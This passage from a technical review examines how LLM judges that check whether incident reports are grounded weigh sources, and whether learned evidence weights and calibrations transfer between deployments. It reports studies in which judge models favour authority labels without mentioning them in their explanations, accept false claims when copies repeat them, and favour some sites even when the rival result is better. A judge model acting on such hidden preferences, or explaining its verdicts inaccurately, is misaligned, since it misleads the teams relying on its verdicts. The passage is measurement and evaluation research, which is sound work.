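where s² is the trial's sampling variance and τ² is the genuine variation between trials. The less certain the bias, the less the trial counts.

Experts can supply μ and σ. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) asked experts for their opinions on the biases in eight studies of a treatment in pregnancy. Adjusting for these biases moved the combined estimate about 10% further from "no effect" and almost tripled its variance. In the same year, Nicky Welton and colleagues proposed estimating μ and σ from past meta-analyses instead, by comparing the results of flawed and sound trials of the same treatment. This requires a large collection of trials, such as the 2,443 trials in 228 meta-analyses that Savović, Turner and colleagues (2017) assembled in *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials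 in Cochrane Reviews*.

Rhodes, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*, tried both methods on two meta-analyses, with 12 experts giving opinions. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no effect:

| Adjustment | Antibody treatment to prevent sepsis in newborns | Antidepressants for physically ill people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 (0.27 to 1.00) | 2.56 (1.94 to 3.54) |
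| Learned from past trials | 0.78 (0.35 to 1.22) | 2.30 (1.71 to 2.77) |
| Experts' opinions | 0.67 (0.32 to 1.07) | 2.24 (1.69 to 3.08) |

The methods agreed closely on antidepressants. For the antibody treatment, the learned adjustment was about twice as large as the experts', but the ranges overlapped so much that a doctor would probably conclude from either one that the evidence of a benefit is weak.

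When the experts worked from descriptions of the trials alone, differences between trials explained only 16% of the variation in their estimates for the antibody trials and 19% for the antidepressant trials. Most of the rest came from differences between experts. When the experts could also see the biases estimated from past trials, differences between trials explained 65% and 79% of the variation. Showing experts these estimates makes their opinions more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, since people who start from the same information tend to give similar answers.

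Turner, Rhodes and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases*, made a more direct comparison. They took the flawed trials that a statistical model rated most and least biased from each of 101 meta-analyses, and asked experts which was more biased. Three of six experts judged each pair, without seeing the trials' results. They called the two trials equally biased in 68% of judgments. When they chose one, they agreed with the model 79% of the time both on whether staff could predict which treatment the next patient would get and on whether people knew which treatment a patient had received. Agreement was little better than chance on how the trial generated its random sequence (59%) and on missing data (56%).

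Nobody knows the true bias in these trials, so the disagreements don't show whether the experts or the model came closer. The experts also saw only summaries, and some wanted the full papers. The model relied on expert opinion too, because it learned from reviewers' ratings of each trial's flaws. People had decided what counted as a flaw and which trials had it, and the model estimated only the size of the effect from the data.

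## Which sources do judge models already trust?

A language model used as a judge treats some sources as more believable than others before anyone gives it a weight table, probably because of how people write about those sources in its training data. Nobody chose these implicit weights, and an explicit table does not replace them. In GSAR, for example, Kamelhar's formula starts from labels the judge has already assigned.

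Suppose a report says that a database uses port 5433. An engineer's message gives that number, but the runbook gives 5432. If the judge accepts the runbook's number, it labels the claim contradicted, and the claim gets no credit, no matter how much weight the table gives to engineers' messages. Raising that weight would lower the score further.

A table of weights can also repeat a discount that the judge already applies. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of sound claims that rest on official pages but only 60% of those that rest on forum posts. With equal weights, the sound forum claims already get two-thirds as much credit on average. A team that sets the forum weight to 0.67 lowers that ratio to about 0.44, probably without realising it.

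Researchers say a model has a source preference when changing the source's name, but not the content, changes the model's output. Most of their experiments use models that answer questions or choose products, and only some use judge models.

### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 models on facts that none of them could have learned. Each model saw two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one value, such as a nationality, and the model had to say which value was right. The study used 7,440 such conflicts and showed each in both orders.

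Schuster and colleagues recorded the probability the model gave each answer when the tables had no sources. They then attributed the tables to invented sources, such as a civil registry, a local newspaper, a named person or a social media account, and recorded the probabilities again. If attributing one answer's table to a registry and the other's to a social media account raises the first answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.65, the preference for the registry is 0.15.

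The combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Agreement between the models' rankings was 0.74, where 1 means identical rankings. All 13 models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

Asking a model which source is more credible is an unreliable way to find its preferences. Schuster and colleagues compared the models' stated preferences with their behaviour in 195 cases. The stated preference pointed the same way as the behaviour but was stronger in 139 cases, and it contradicted the behaviour in 38.

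Repetition overrode the ranking. When two social media users gave the same answer in two identical tables and a government source disagreed, all 13 models switched to the social media answer. They did the same when a single user's table appeared twice. But when one table carried both users' names, the models kept the government source's answer. Repeating the text mattered much more than the number of people behind it. Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

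These models were answering questions, but judges have the same weakness. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) asked three judge models whether claims were true, with and without news reports supporting them. The table gives the share of false claims about well-known facts that each judge accepted:

| Judge | No report | Three identical reports | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|
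| Phi-4 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.31 |

The reports carried the names of different invented outlets, so some increase is reasonable. Gemini Pro accepted none of the false claims when it was given a note about where the reports came from. A judge may not detect that three messages in an incident channel repeat one alert, so the system should remove or mark the copies beforehand.

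### Real news outlets, journals and shops

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 mostly small models on sources familiar to the models. In one experiment, for each of 3,855 news events, the model had to choose one of three articles, which came from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the outlets' names changed which articles they chose. A right-leaning article was chosen more often when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

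This may be reasonable, since an outlet's record is some evidence of how carefully it checked a story, and a reader with little time might use it too. The models' preferences also depended on the subject. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons when the paper was about health, but in only 19% when it was about computer vision. A fixed weight for the journal could not reflect that difference.

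However, telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect on these preferences and sometimes strengthened them. It worked better to tell the models what to look for. When GPT-4.1 Nano chose between sellers on Amazon, an instruction to prioritise price raised how often it chose the cheapest one from 48.4% to 70%.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, used live web searches. They gave 12 AI agents 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or scholarly papers, each with specific requirements. A separate language model checked which requirements each search result met. Song and colleagues then compared results from different websites that met the same requirements, rotating each list so that every result appeared once in every position. All 12 agents preferred some sites and avoided others for all three types of request. For example, all 12 preferred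 Walmart, but only two preferred Target.

They next compared pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only cases where the agent chose exactly one of the two. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from a site the agent avoided, the agent chose the worse one 68% of the time (the median across agents and domains). This fell to 2% when the sites were swapped, and was 19% when both sites were neutral.

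The 68% may overstate the effect of the name, because results from preferred sites could have had other advantages that the requirements didn't cover. A second experiment avoided this problem by keeping each result's text and swapping only the displayed site. Agents still chose the same product 19 to 65 percentage points more often under the preferred site's name, depending on the agent. The differences were smaller for papers (9 to 21 points) and accommodation (3 to 24 points).

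Agents relied on the source partly to fill in missing facts. If a request set a price limit and a result gave no price, an agent might argue that the preferred shop was usually cheap. When both results showed the same acceptable price, all five models tested chose the preferred shop less often, by 3 to 28 points. Telling the agents that a shop's web address had nothing to do with its prices made almost no difference. Telling them that the other shop was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points.

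Both studies found that a specific instruction worked better than a general instruction to be impartial. A grounding judge may therefore do better with "the service catalogue overrides the runbook on ownership" than with "treat all sources fairly", although neither study tested this on a judge.

### How training can turn a source into a shortcut

Song and colleagues also showed one way such a preference can arise. They trained three small models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one in each pair more likely. Each of the 5,000 training pairs involved two products, and the better response chose the product that more closely matched the request. The researchers then labelled the products with invented shop names, such as Kelto and Varnis.

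In one version of the training data, the target shop had the better product in half of the pairs. In the others, it had the better product in 80% or 20% of them. The test used pairs of equally good products, so a model that looked only at the products would choose the target shop about half the time:

| Share of training pairs in which the target shop had the better product | How often the trained models chose it between equal products |
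|---|---|
| 50% | 49% to 51% |
| 80% | 70% to 75% |
| 20% | 25% to 29% |

The shop's name became a shortcut because it predicted the labels well, even though every label was correct and nobody rewarded the models for choosing a shop. A judge trained on graded claims could learn a similar shortcut. If 80% of the runbook claims in its training data were sound, it might accept new claims because they cite the runbook, without checking whether the runbook contains them.

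Training on balanced data can weaken an existing preference. The three models initially chose Amazon over an equally good rival 54% to 63% of the time. After training on pairs in which Amazon had the better product half the time, they chose it 50% to 52% of the time. But if one source is more reliable, balancing also removes useful information from the judge. Balancing therefore makes much more sense when a weight table will supply that information later than when the judge's verdict is final.

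### Which of these findings apply to judges?

Judge models respond to labels that suggest authority. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better answer in each of 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. They added a sentence to each answer about who had written it, then swapped the sentences. GPT-4o chose a factual answer 18 percentage points more often when it was labelled "human expert" and the other "unknown source" than when the labels were reversed. The difference was 7 points when the labels were "human" and "unknown".

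None of GPT-4o's explanations for its choices mentioned these labels. For each of the six models, at most 2% of explanations mentioned whether a human or a language model had written an answer. A team that reads its judge's explanations will therefore probably miss the effect.

The problem persists in models newer than those six. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested five language-model judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5. It counts a judge as biased only if a cue changes clearly more than 5 in 100 verdicts beyond those that would change by chance. Three of the five judges were biased in one test of authority, and all five in another that put the cue on the better answer.

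Both studies attached the cue to the answer being judged, whereas a grounding judge sees source names on the evidence. The ranking in *Whose Facts Win?* probably carries over when two pieces of evidence conflict, since the judge must then choose between them, much as the models in that study did. The 68% figure for shopping agents is less likely to carry over. If a log line matches the claim exactly, its source should make little difference to whether it supports the claim. A vague or incomplete log leaves more room for the source's name to matter, as the missing prices did.

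A team can test its own judge by swapping the source names on a sample of evidence and counting how many verdicts change. It can also hide the names while the judge checks support, then use the weight table to account for the source. Song and colleagues hid the names from the model that checked requirements, and its agreement with people (0.65 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect) was about the same as people's agreement with each other (0.67 to 0.72).

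In the same study, removing site names and addresses from search results weakened the agents' preferences but did not eliminate them. Removing names may also take away information a judge needs to settle a conflict between two sources.

It may also help to show the judge one source at a time. The six models in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) criticised every impossible statistic when asked to review it on its own. When the same statistic came from one of four sources, they treated it as a sign of credibility. The prompt also changed, so the number of sources may not fully explain the difference.

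### How far do judges agree with one another?

If every judge had the same implicit weights, a team could measure them once and correct for them. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured a related kind of weight by having 21 models judge 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 attributes such as clarity, groundedness and warmth. Two models mostly chose whichever answer came second, so the main analysis uses the other 19.

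For each judge, they fitted the formula

P(judge prefers answer A) = σ(b + w₁·d₁ + … + w₈₇·d₈₇)

Here d₁ is 1 if the judge found more of the first attribute in answer A, −1 if it found more in answer B, and 0 if its verdict was unclear or changed with the order of the answers. The function σ turns the total into a probability, b is a constant, and each fitted weight w measures how strongly its attribute predicts the judge's overall choice.

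The average correlation between two judges' weights was 0.609, or 0.645 after a correction for estimation error. Weights fitted to two halves of the same judge's data had a reliability between 0.911 and 0.986. So each judge's weights are stable but differ considerably from other judges' weights. The weight on groundedness varied about 3.5 times as much between judges as estimation error would explain.

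The judges agreed more about the attributes themselves. Even when two judges preferred different answers, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons in which both had a consistent view. But agreement on factual accuracy, which matters more for judging grounding than warmth does, was only 64%.

None of the 87 attributes is a type of source, so *JudgeProfile* doesn't show how much judges agree about sources. It does give teams a reason to test again whenever they replace the judge model, because the new model's priorities may differ even if the weight table stays the same.

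### A sensible default, or one culture's idea of authority?

AuthorityBench offers the best evidence that models' assessments of sources can be useful. Its labels come from PageRank, which counts a link from a high-scoring site as an endorsement and gives a website the same authority on every topic. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a respected specialist blog can score below a general news site, and that some official websites score badly because few other sites link to them.

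Models have learned something close to PageRank. When Qwen3-32B ranked sites from their domain names alone, its rankings had a correlation of up to 0.75 with PageRank. When the model scored a whole list of sites at once, adding text from the pages reduced the correlation from 0.74 to 0.63.

Yao and colleagues then tested whether this knowledge helps with 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs. Each question came with ten web pages. A model scored the pages by their relevance, by their usefulness for answering the question, or by the authority of their web addresses, and then answered from the best page. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

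| Model | All ten pages | Most relevant page | Most useful page | Most authoritative page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3 | 51.7 | 60.0 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0 | 63.3 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.8 | 37.5 | 49.2 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5 | 42.5 | 51.7 | 63.3 |

Authority ranked first with all five models, even though the model scoring it did not have the pages' text. Each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points because the test used 120 questions, but the pattern is consistent. However, the test favors authority, because the researchers chose subjects with a lot of online misinformation and mixed sites with high and low PageRank.

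*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) is less encouraging. It measured how much models changed their answers after a user told them what a source had said. The size of the change correlated at only 0.03 with the source's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. A further analysis found a correlation of 0.46 with the models' own estimates of reliability, so the models acted on their estimates, but the estimates were poor. It may be easier to tell a medical institution from a lifestyle blog than to rank many named sources by accuracy.

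The agreement among models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Khan and colleagues suggest that models rank sources similarly because their training data overlap. If so, 13 models that rank government first do not provide 13 independent pieces of evidence, just as a runbook copied from a wiki does not confirm the wiki. Khan and colleagues also did not find a simple cause in the data. How often an outlet's name appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" did not explain its rank.

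*Whose Facts Win?* tested models only in English, with American-style newspaper titles and common American names. The ranking isn't limited to American developers, since some of the models came from the Chinese company Alibaba, but the same models might rank sources differently in another language. Schuster and colleagues warn that no ranking is right in every context. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture an institution and that an official account can leave out people with direct experience. They also cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which puts an individual above a newspaper.

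The shared ranking is therefore a reasonable starting point for public factual questions when a judge has no other information about the sources. It is a poor guide to a company's internal documents, because a judge that favours institutions may give more weight to an official runbook than to the engineer who changed the port that morning.

Information about a source's accuracy can change how much a model trusts it by default. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed a source's answer more often when the source's stated past accuracy was higher, even though the source and the claim stayed the same. A company that has checked its runbook against the live system could therefore tell the judge how accurate the runbook was. But the answers in that experiment were false, so higher stated accuracy also led the models to accept more false answers.

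## When do learned weights fail outside the deployment they came from?

The two problems behind Kamelhar's word "overfit", noise from too few grades and a difference in grading rules, need different fixes. Grading more reports from the old deployment reduces the noise. It doesn't help if graders in the new deployment rank the evidence differently, and it won't reveal that they do.

Suppose hospital A has an assistant that answers questions from its staff, who must follow the hospital's own protocol. The ideal weights there are 1.0 for a hospital protocol and 0.5 for the national guideline. Service B advises callers from the public across the country. One hospital's protocol is poor support for general advice, so the ideal weights at B are 0.3 for a hospital protocol and 1.0 for the national guideline.

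A team estimates the guideline's weight from A's graded reports and then uses it at B. If the estimate is right on average for A, its expected squared error at B is its variance plus (0.5 − 1.0)², or 0.25. Suppose 100 reports give a standard error of 0.2, so that 10,000 reports give 0.02:

| Graded reports from A | Expected squared error at A | Expected squared error at B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0400 | 0.2900 |
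| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.2504 |

The extra grades remove 99% of the error at A but only 14% of the error at B. A team that tested the weights only on held-out reports from A would miss the error of 0.25 that remains at B.

Plotting performance against the number of grades helps distinguish the failures, because noise shrinks as grades accumulate. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao and colleagues also fitted attribute weights to the preferences recorded in each of 17 datasets. On the three datasets where they varied the number of labels, the gains levelled off after 128 to 256 labels. By then, noise is no longer the main problem, and labels from another dataset may need different weights. The wordier answer tended to win in Nectar, a collection of preferences labelled by AI, and to lose in PPE Best-of-K, a benchmark, so a single weight for verbosity would probably have the wrong sign on one of them.

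### Why no mixture of grades suits both deployments

The team could pool grades from A and B. Suppose the learned weights are then the average of the two ideal sets, and the judge follows the source with the higher weight when a protocol and the guideline conflict, much as RA-RAG's weighted vote does.

| Share of grades from A | Protocol | Guideline | The judge sides with | Conflicts decided wrongly at |
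|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.55 | Protocol | B |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 | Guideline | A |

When A supplies more than about 58% of the grades, the judge is wrong about B's conflicts. Below that share, it is wrong about A's. A better estimation method wouldn't help, because the protocol has to outweigh the guideline in A, and the guideline has to outweigh the protocol in B.

In a linear regression with uncorrelated predictors and a separate baseline for each deployment, the pooled weight for a type of evidence is an average in which each deployment's influence depends on both its number of reports and how much its use of that evidence varies. Suppose A and B each supply 100 reports, but protocols appear in 50 of A's and only 4 of B's. A then has 87% of the influence on the protocol's weight, which comes out at 0.91 instead of the 0.65 that equal influence would give. If both deployments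 cite the guideline equally often, its weight stays at 0.75. The judge therefore favors the protocol when the two conflict, which is wrong for B even though B supplied half the reports.

The wrong weights can change what GSAR does with a report, even though it doesn't use weights to settle conflicts. For example, a report at B might have one claim that a hospital protocol supports and one that cites the guideline without support. It scores 0.3 / 1.3 = 0.23 with B's weights and 1.0 / 1.5 = 0.67 with A's. Under the default thresholds, the higher score leads only to a rewrite, while the lower one would have sent the agents back to investigate.

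### What separate weights require

Giving each deployment its own weights removes the conflict, because the judge can follow the protocol at A and the guideline at B. This requires every grade in the corpus to be labeled with its deployment, and each deployment to supply some grades. Some of the graded reports must also contain claims that the protocol and the guideline disagree on, or that only one of them supports. Reports whose claims both sources fully support can't show which source should count more.

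With separate weights for each deployment, eight evidence types in 50 deployments make 400 weights. At the 15 to 20 cases per measurement that Dawes reports for ordinary regression, the team would need 6,000 to 8,000 graded reports. Partial pooling, which estimates each deployment's weights as a compromise between its own data and the overall average, can reduce the number of reports needed, but a deployment with no grades would still get the average weights.

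The weights can also depend on a known feature of the deployment. Let z be 1 if the users work for the hospital that wrote the protocol and 0 if they don't. The formula 0.3 + 0.7·z gives the right protocol weight at both A and B, and gives a weight of 1.0 at a new hospital without any grades from there. But the formula is based on only two deployments, and a straight line always fits two points. If a regulator has ordered the new hospital to follow the national guideline instead of its own protocol, the formula will be wrong.

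The team could also tell the judge the local rule in words. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested how well judge models follow such instructions when deciding whether an AI agent's actions broke a written safety policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, almost all in the expected direction. However, rewriting a policy without changing its meaning also changed verdicts, at a rate up to 9.1 percentage points higher than running the same prompt twice. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger judge that they tested separately, such rewriting changed verdicts no more often than rerunning the same prompt did.

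A sentence such as "the national guideline overrides hospital protocols" would therefore probably move a judge's verdicts in the right direction, although a team should try several wordings. Weng and colleagues varied how strict the policy was, not which source had priority, so this is an extrapolation.

### Moving a calibrated judge to a new task

The most detailed evidence on transfer concerns a judge's score scale. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked judge models for the probability that an answer was correct. They used one task to learn a formula for adjusting these probabilities, then applied the formula to another task. The eight tasks included mathematics, summarisation and code, with 40 answers each. They moved every judge's formula from each task to each of the others, with two different models writing the answers, which gave 1,176 transfers across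 13 judges.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the judge's probability by a number T. If T is 2, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and one of 0.50 stays the same, so the formula reduces overconfidence. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a number a and adds a constant b, so it can also move all the probabilities up or down.

Afrin and Shihab measured the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which the formula made this score worse than leaving the judge alone. The table covers the eight main judges, with 448 transfers for each model that wrote the answers:

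| Formula | Learned on | Average change in Brier score | Harm rate | Harm rate with the second answer-writing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | One other task | −0.052 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Temperature scaling | One other task | −0.147 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other tasks | −0.163 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Platt scaling did harm in about a third of the main transfers, although the 95% confidence interval is wide (0.18 to 0.48). The constant b is probably part of the reason, because it reflects how often answers in the original task are correct. In 20.3% of the fits, a was below 0.01, so the judge's output had nearly no effect and every answer got about the same probability. That probability would be roughly the share of correct answers in the original task, which may be far too high or too low for another task.

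Noise also contributed, since each single-task formula was learned from only 24 answers. But formulas learned from just 16 answers in the new task did harm less often, so the source of the labels mattered too.

Platt scaling fitted on another task did more harm to judges whose probabilities were better to begin with. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it worsened the Brier score on average and in 55% of transfers. It also worsened Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on average, though that result comes from one judge and 56 transfers.

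### Why equal accuracy is not enough

Afrin and Shihab found that the accuracy gap, the difference in the share of correct answers between two tasks, was a weak predictor of bad transfer. Its correlation with the change in the Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25 (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.55), and only 0.09 with the second answer-writing model. Measuring the gap with the same labels used to judge the result would have inflated the first correlation to 0.44.

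They also prove that a judge's average error can differ between two new deployments even when accuracy is the same in both (their Proposition 4). Suppose a judge gives half of all claims a probability of 1/4 and the other half 3/4, and these probabilities are exactly right in the original deployment, so half the claims are correct overall. One new deployment is identical. In another, 3/4 of the claims scored 1/4 are correct, but only 1/4 of those scored 3/4 are. Half the claims are still correct in each, so the accuracy gap is 0 in both, but the judge's average error is 0 in the first and 1/2 in the second.

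This pattern could arise if the protocol and the guideline swap authority between A and B. A judge that scores claims from the protocol 3/4 and claims from the guideline 1/4 could then be right at A and wrong about every group of claims at B, even though graders at both places accept half of the claims overall.

Temperature scaling couldn't repair this even with perfect data from B, because it never changes the order of two scores. Platt scaling as Afrin and Shihab use it couldn't either, because they don't allow a to be negative. At best, every claim would get a score of 1/2, which would be correct on average but wouldn't help in choosing between claims. The judge would need new evidence weights, or a different rule for deciding which claims have support.

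### What ungraded reports cannot show

Afrin and Shihab's Proposition 5 shows that adapting the weights to a new deployment from its reports alone can't be guaranteed to work without an assumption about how the deployment's labels relate to its cases. Using only reports would be convenient because a new deployment usually has many reports and few grades.

Suppose every ungraded case in the new deployment looks the same and gets the same score from the judge. In one possible world 1/4 of these cases are correct, and in another 3/4 are. The ungraded data are identical in both worlds, so any procedure must return the same probability q in both. Its error is |q − 1/4| in one world and |q − 3/4| in the other. Since 1/4 and 3/4 are 1/2 apart, at least one error must be 1/4 or more. Choosing q = 1/2 makes both errors 1/4, which is the smallest possible worst-case error.

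In the hospital example, a million ungraded questions from B might show which subjects callers ask about, but not whether B's graders would accept a hospital protocol as support. B could supply that information with either a written rule or grades.

The proposition still allows learned weights to be corrected when the new deployment grades by the same rule and differs only in its mix of cases, such as a hospital with the same rules as A but more children among its patients. A team can then use importance weighting, which gives more influence to the old graded cases that resemble the new deployment's reports. Afrin and Shihab prove that exact importance weighting recovers the new deployment's expected loss if the rule is unchanged and the old data cover the new kinds of case.

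They also tested the method on artificial data. When only the mix changed, in a case designed to make weighting matter, the method reduced the Brier score of Platt scaling from 0.324 to 0.256. When the relation between scores and correctness reversed, it made no difference (0.314 against 0.313). It also made no difference on the real tasks, because their texts overlapped so little that a simple classifier could nearly always tell which task a text came from. The result on the real tasks doesn't show whether their grading rules differed, since the method fails without similar cases either way.

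### Corrections learned from human ratings

*Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) provides a second test of transfer. The method leaves a judge model's parameters fixed and adds a learned correction to its internal activations, so that its predicted ratings match the spread of human ratings. The paper compares this method with fine-tuning, which changes those parameters, and with Dirichlet calibration, which adjusts only the judge's final rating probabilities.

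For seven benchmarks with five-point ratings, they trained each correction on one benchmark and applied it to the other six. The scores measure the error in the predicted ratings, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of the improvement over the uncorrected judge that survived the move:

| Correction | Trained on the same benchmark | Trained on another benchmark | Improvement kept |
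|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.096 | 1.096 | – |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.473 | 0.850 | 39% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.450 | 0.786 | 48% |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.489 | 0.732 | 60% |

All three corrections still helped on average on other benchmarks, but much less than on their own. Dirichlet calibration was the worst of the three on its own benchmark and the best on others, so a team that compared the methods only on the original benchmark would have chosen the wrong one for use elsewhere.

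A correction trained on ratings of summaries' fluency transferred almost perfectly to ratings of their factual consistency, scoring 0.201 compared with 0.199 for a correction trained on consistency itself. Fluency and consistency are very different qualities, but about 85% of the ratings for each were 5 out of 5, so the correction could do well by predicting a 5 most of the time. A successful transfer therefore doesn't always mean that two sets of graders use the same standard. Lyu and colleagues describe these transfer tests as preliminary.

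This study and the audit by Afrin and Shihab moved score adjustments and corrections to a judge's output from one deployment to another, not evidence weights, so they support Kamelhar's worry only by analogy. Evidence weights could transfer better or worse than those adjustments and corrections. A weight table has few numbers, and some may reflect facts that hold nearly everywhere, such as a sensor being more reliable than a guess. But a wrong table can reverse the order of two reports, which a temperature can't do.

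*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) examines a task closer to grounding. It tests eight automatic scorers against human labels of whether cited evidence supports a sentence. A scorer trained to recognise whether one text implies another had an AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) of 0.90 on a dataset of short claims but 0.53 on a dataset of long answers. BERTScore, which measures how similar the words in two texts are, rose from 0.69 on the short claims to 0.91 on the long answers.

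Choosing a single scorer amounts to giving it a weight of 1 and the others 0. Ding and colleagues chose the scorer with the best average on all datasets but one. On the remaining dataset, its AUROC was on average 0.172 below that of the best scorer there. When they used a scorer called MiniCheck on every dataset, the gap was only 0.044, but they identified it as the best fixed choice after seeing all the results. The scorers may perform poorly on some kinds of text even when the grading rules are the same, which would be another reason to test a judge in the deployment where it will be used.

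### When pooling helps

The temperature scaling results suggest that pooling tasks can help. Scaling learned from all seven other tasks improved the Brier score by 0.163, compared with 0.147 for scaling learned from a single task, though its harm rate was slightly higher. The judges were often overconfident, and when a fault appears in most tasks, it is reasonable to learn the correction from many of them at once.

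The main judges' average Brier score was 0.414 before any adjustment, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving every answer a probability of 0.5. Pooled temperature scaling lowered the average to about 0.251, so it mostly removed unjustified confidence. This improvement doesn't show that pooling can find the right order of authority for a new deployment.

Pooling did better still in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026). A system that combined four judge models with measures of nonverbal behaviour learned to predict experts' ratings of counselling. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.533 with the ratings when it trained on the other domains, compared with 0.420 when it trained on the domain where it was tested. Extra data explains only part of this difference. With the four judges alone, the advantage was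 0.057, and it fell to 0.042 when the training sets were the same size. The experts probably had similar ideas of good counselling in all three collections. If so, data from the other collections reduces noise without teaching the system a different standard.

*Automated Quality Assessment for LLM-Based Complex Qualitative Coding* (2025) combined two signals of a language model's uncertainty, entropy and confidence, and tested weights from one subject area on another. Every transfer gave a statistically significant correlation, but the correlations were between −0.121 and −0.268, so even the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation. That is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that teams can reuse weights without adjusting them locally.

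The weights learned from partisan news gave confidence more than twice the weight of entropy, while those learned from medical records gave entropy nearly four times the weight of confidence. If both sets work about equally well, the likely reason is that many combinations of related signals rank cases in much the same order, which is how Dawes explained the success of equal weights. This doesn't apply when a hospital protocol and a national guideline give opposite instructions, because the judge has to follow one or the other.

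A team could therefore pool the weights on which deployments agree and keep only the others separate. Hospital A and service B might agree on how much a laboratory result should count relative to a model's own inference, and grades from both would make that estimate more precise. But it is hard to know which weights differ before B has graded anything.

### Expert-set weights come from somewhere too

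Expert-set weights arguably have the same fault. Kamelhar describes GSAR's defaults, for example, as the weights "used in our production deployment", so another company that adopts them also adopts one team's view of runbooks, alerts and missing signals. If hospital A's experts chose 1.0 and 0.5 from their own knowledge, those weights would be just as wrong at hospital B as if a regression had produced them.

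Kamelhar's own tests give a small sign that GSAR's weights may work less well outside the deployment they came from. On 50 of the FEVER summaries deliberately written to overreach, GSAR's scores had a rank correlation of −0.24 with grades from Claude Opus 4.7, so higher scores went with slightly worse grades, if anything. Kamelhar attributes part of the disagreement to statements that evidence is absent, such as "the passages do not mention this". GPT-5.4, the judge, often accepted these as supported, and each added 0.70 to the numerator, while Opus graded the summaries low for fabrications elsewhere in them. Kamelhar suggests lowering the 0.70 weight or changing the judge.

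This is weak evidence against the default weights. The confidence interval runs from −0.49 to 0.02, and 49 of the 50 summaries received 3 or less out of 5, which left little variation in the grades to predict. GSAR's scores for single claims correlated at 0.53 with the same grader's marks, but this doesn't support the weights, since they cancel out when there is only one claim.

As the reply says, a shared expert table can fail for the same reason as a shared learned one. But experts don't need grades, so they can change the table as soon as they have read B's policy. A learning method that has only A's grades can't make that change, and Proposition 5 shows that adding B's ungraded reports would not guarantee that it could.

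## How is a judge calibrated for one deployment, and how many labels does it take?

To address the transfer problem, Kamelhar recommends calibrating GSAR separately in each deployment on 100 to 200 reports that people have graded, but gives no procedure and does not test that number. Research on other judges supplies most of the steps and suggests that the number of labels needed depends mainly on how much the team tries to adjust. Sixteen labels can correct an overconfident score, while 400 may be too few to learn how to combine several scores.

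### The steps

1. Draw a sample of real reports, together with the evidence that the judge had for each.
2. Have graders whom the deployment trusts score every report and mark which of its claims the evidence supports.
3. Set aside about a third of the graded reports for testing.
4. Run the judge on all of them and store the label and evidence type of every claim.
5. On the other two-thirds, adjust the threshold or the score scale and leave the weights alone.
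6. Fit the weights only if there are enough grades, and keep them close to shared values where grades are scarce.
7. Compare each version with the default settings on the test reports.
8. Go back to step 4 whenever the judge model changes.

For step 1, Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* suggests taking examples from production logs and having the team label them pass or fail. Its example set has 10 passes and 20 failures, some obvious and some subtle. Including many failures helps with fitting but exaggerates how common they are, so the team has to correct for that.

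Suppose an incident agent wrote 1,000 reports last month, and the team grades 40 from each of GSAR's three score bands:

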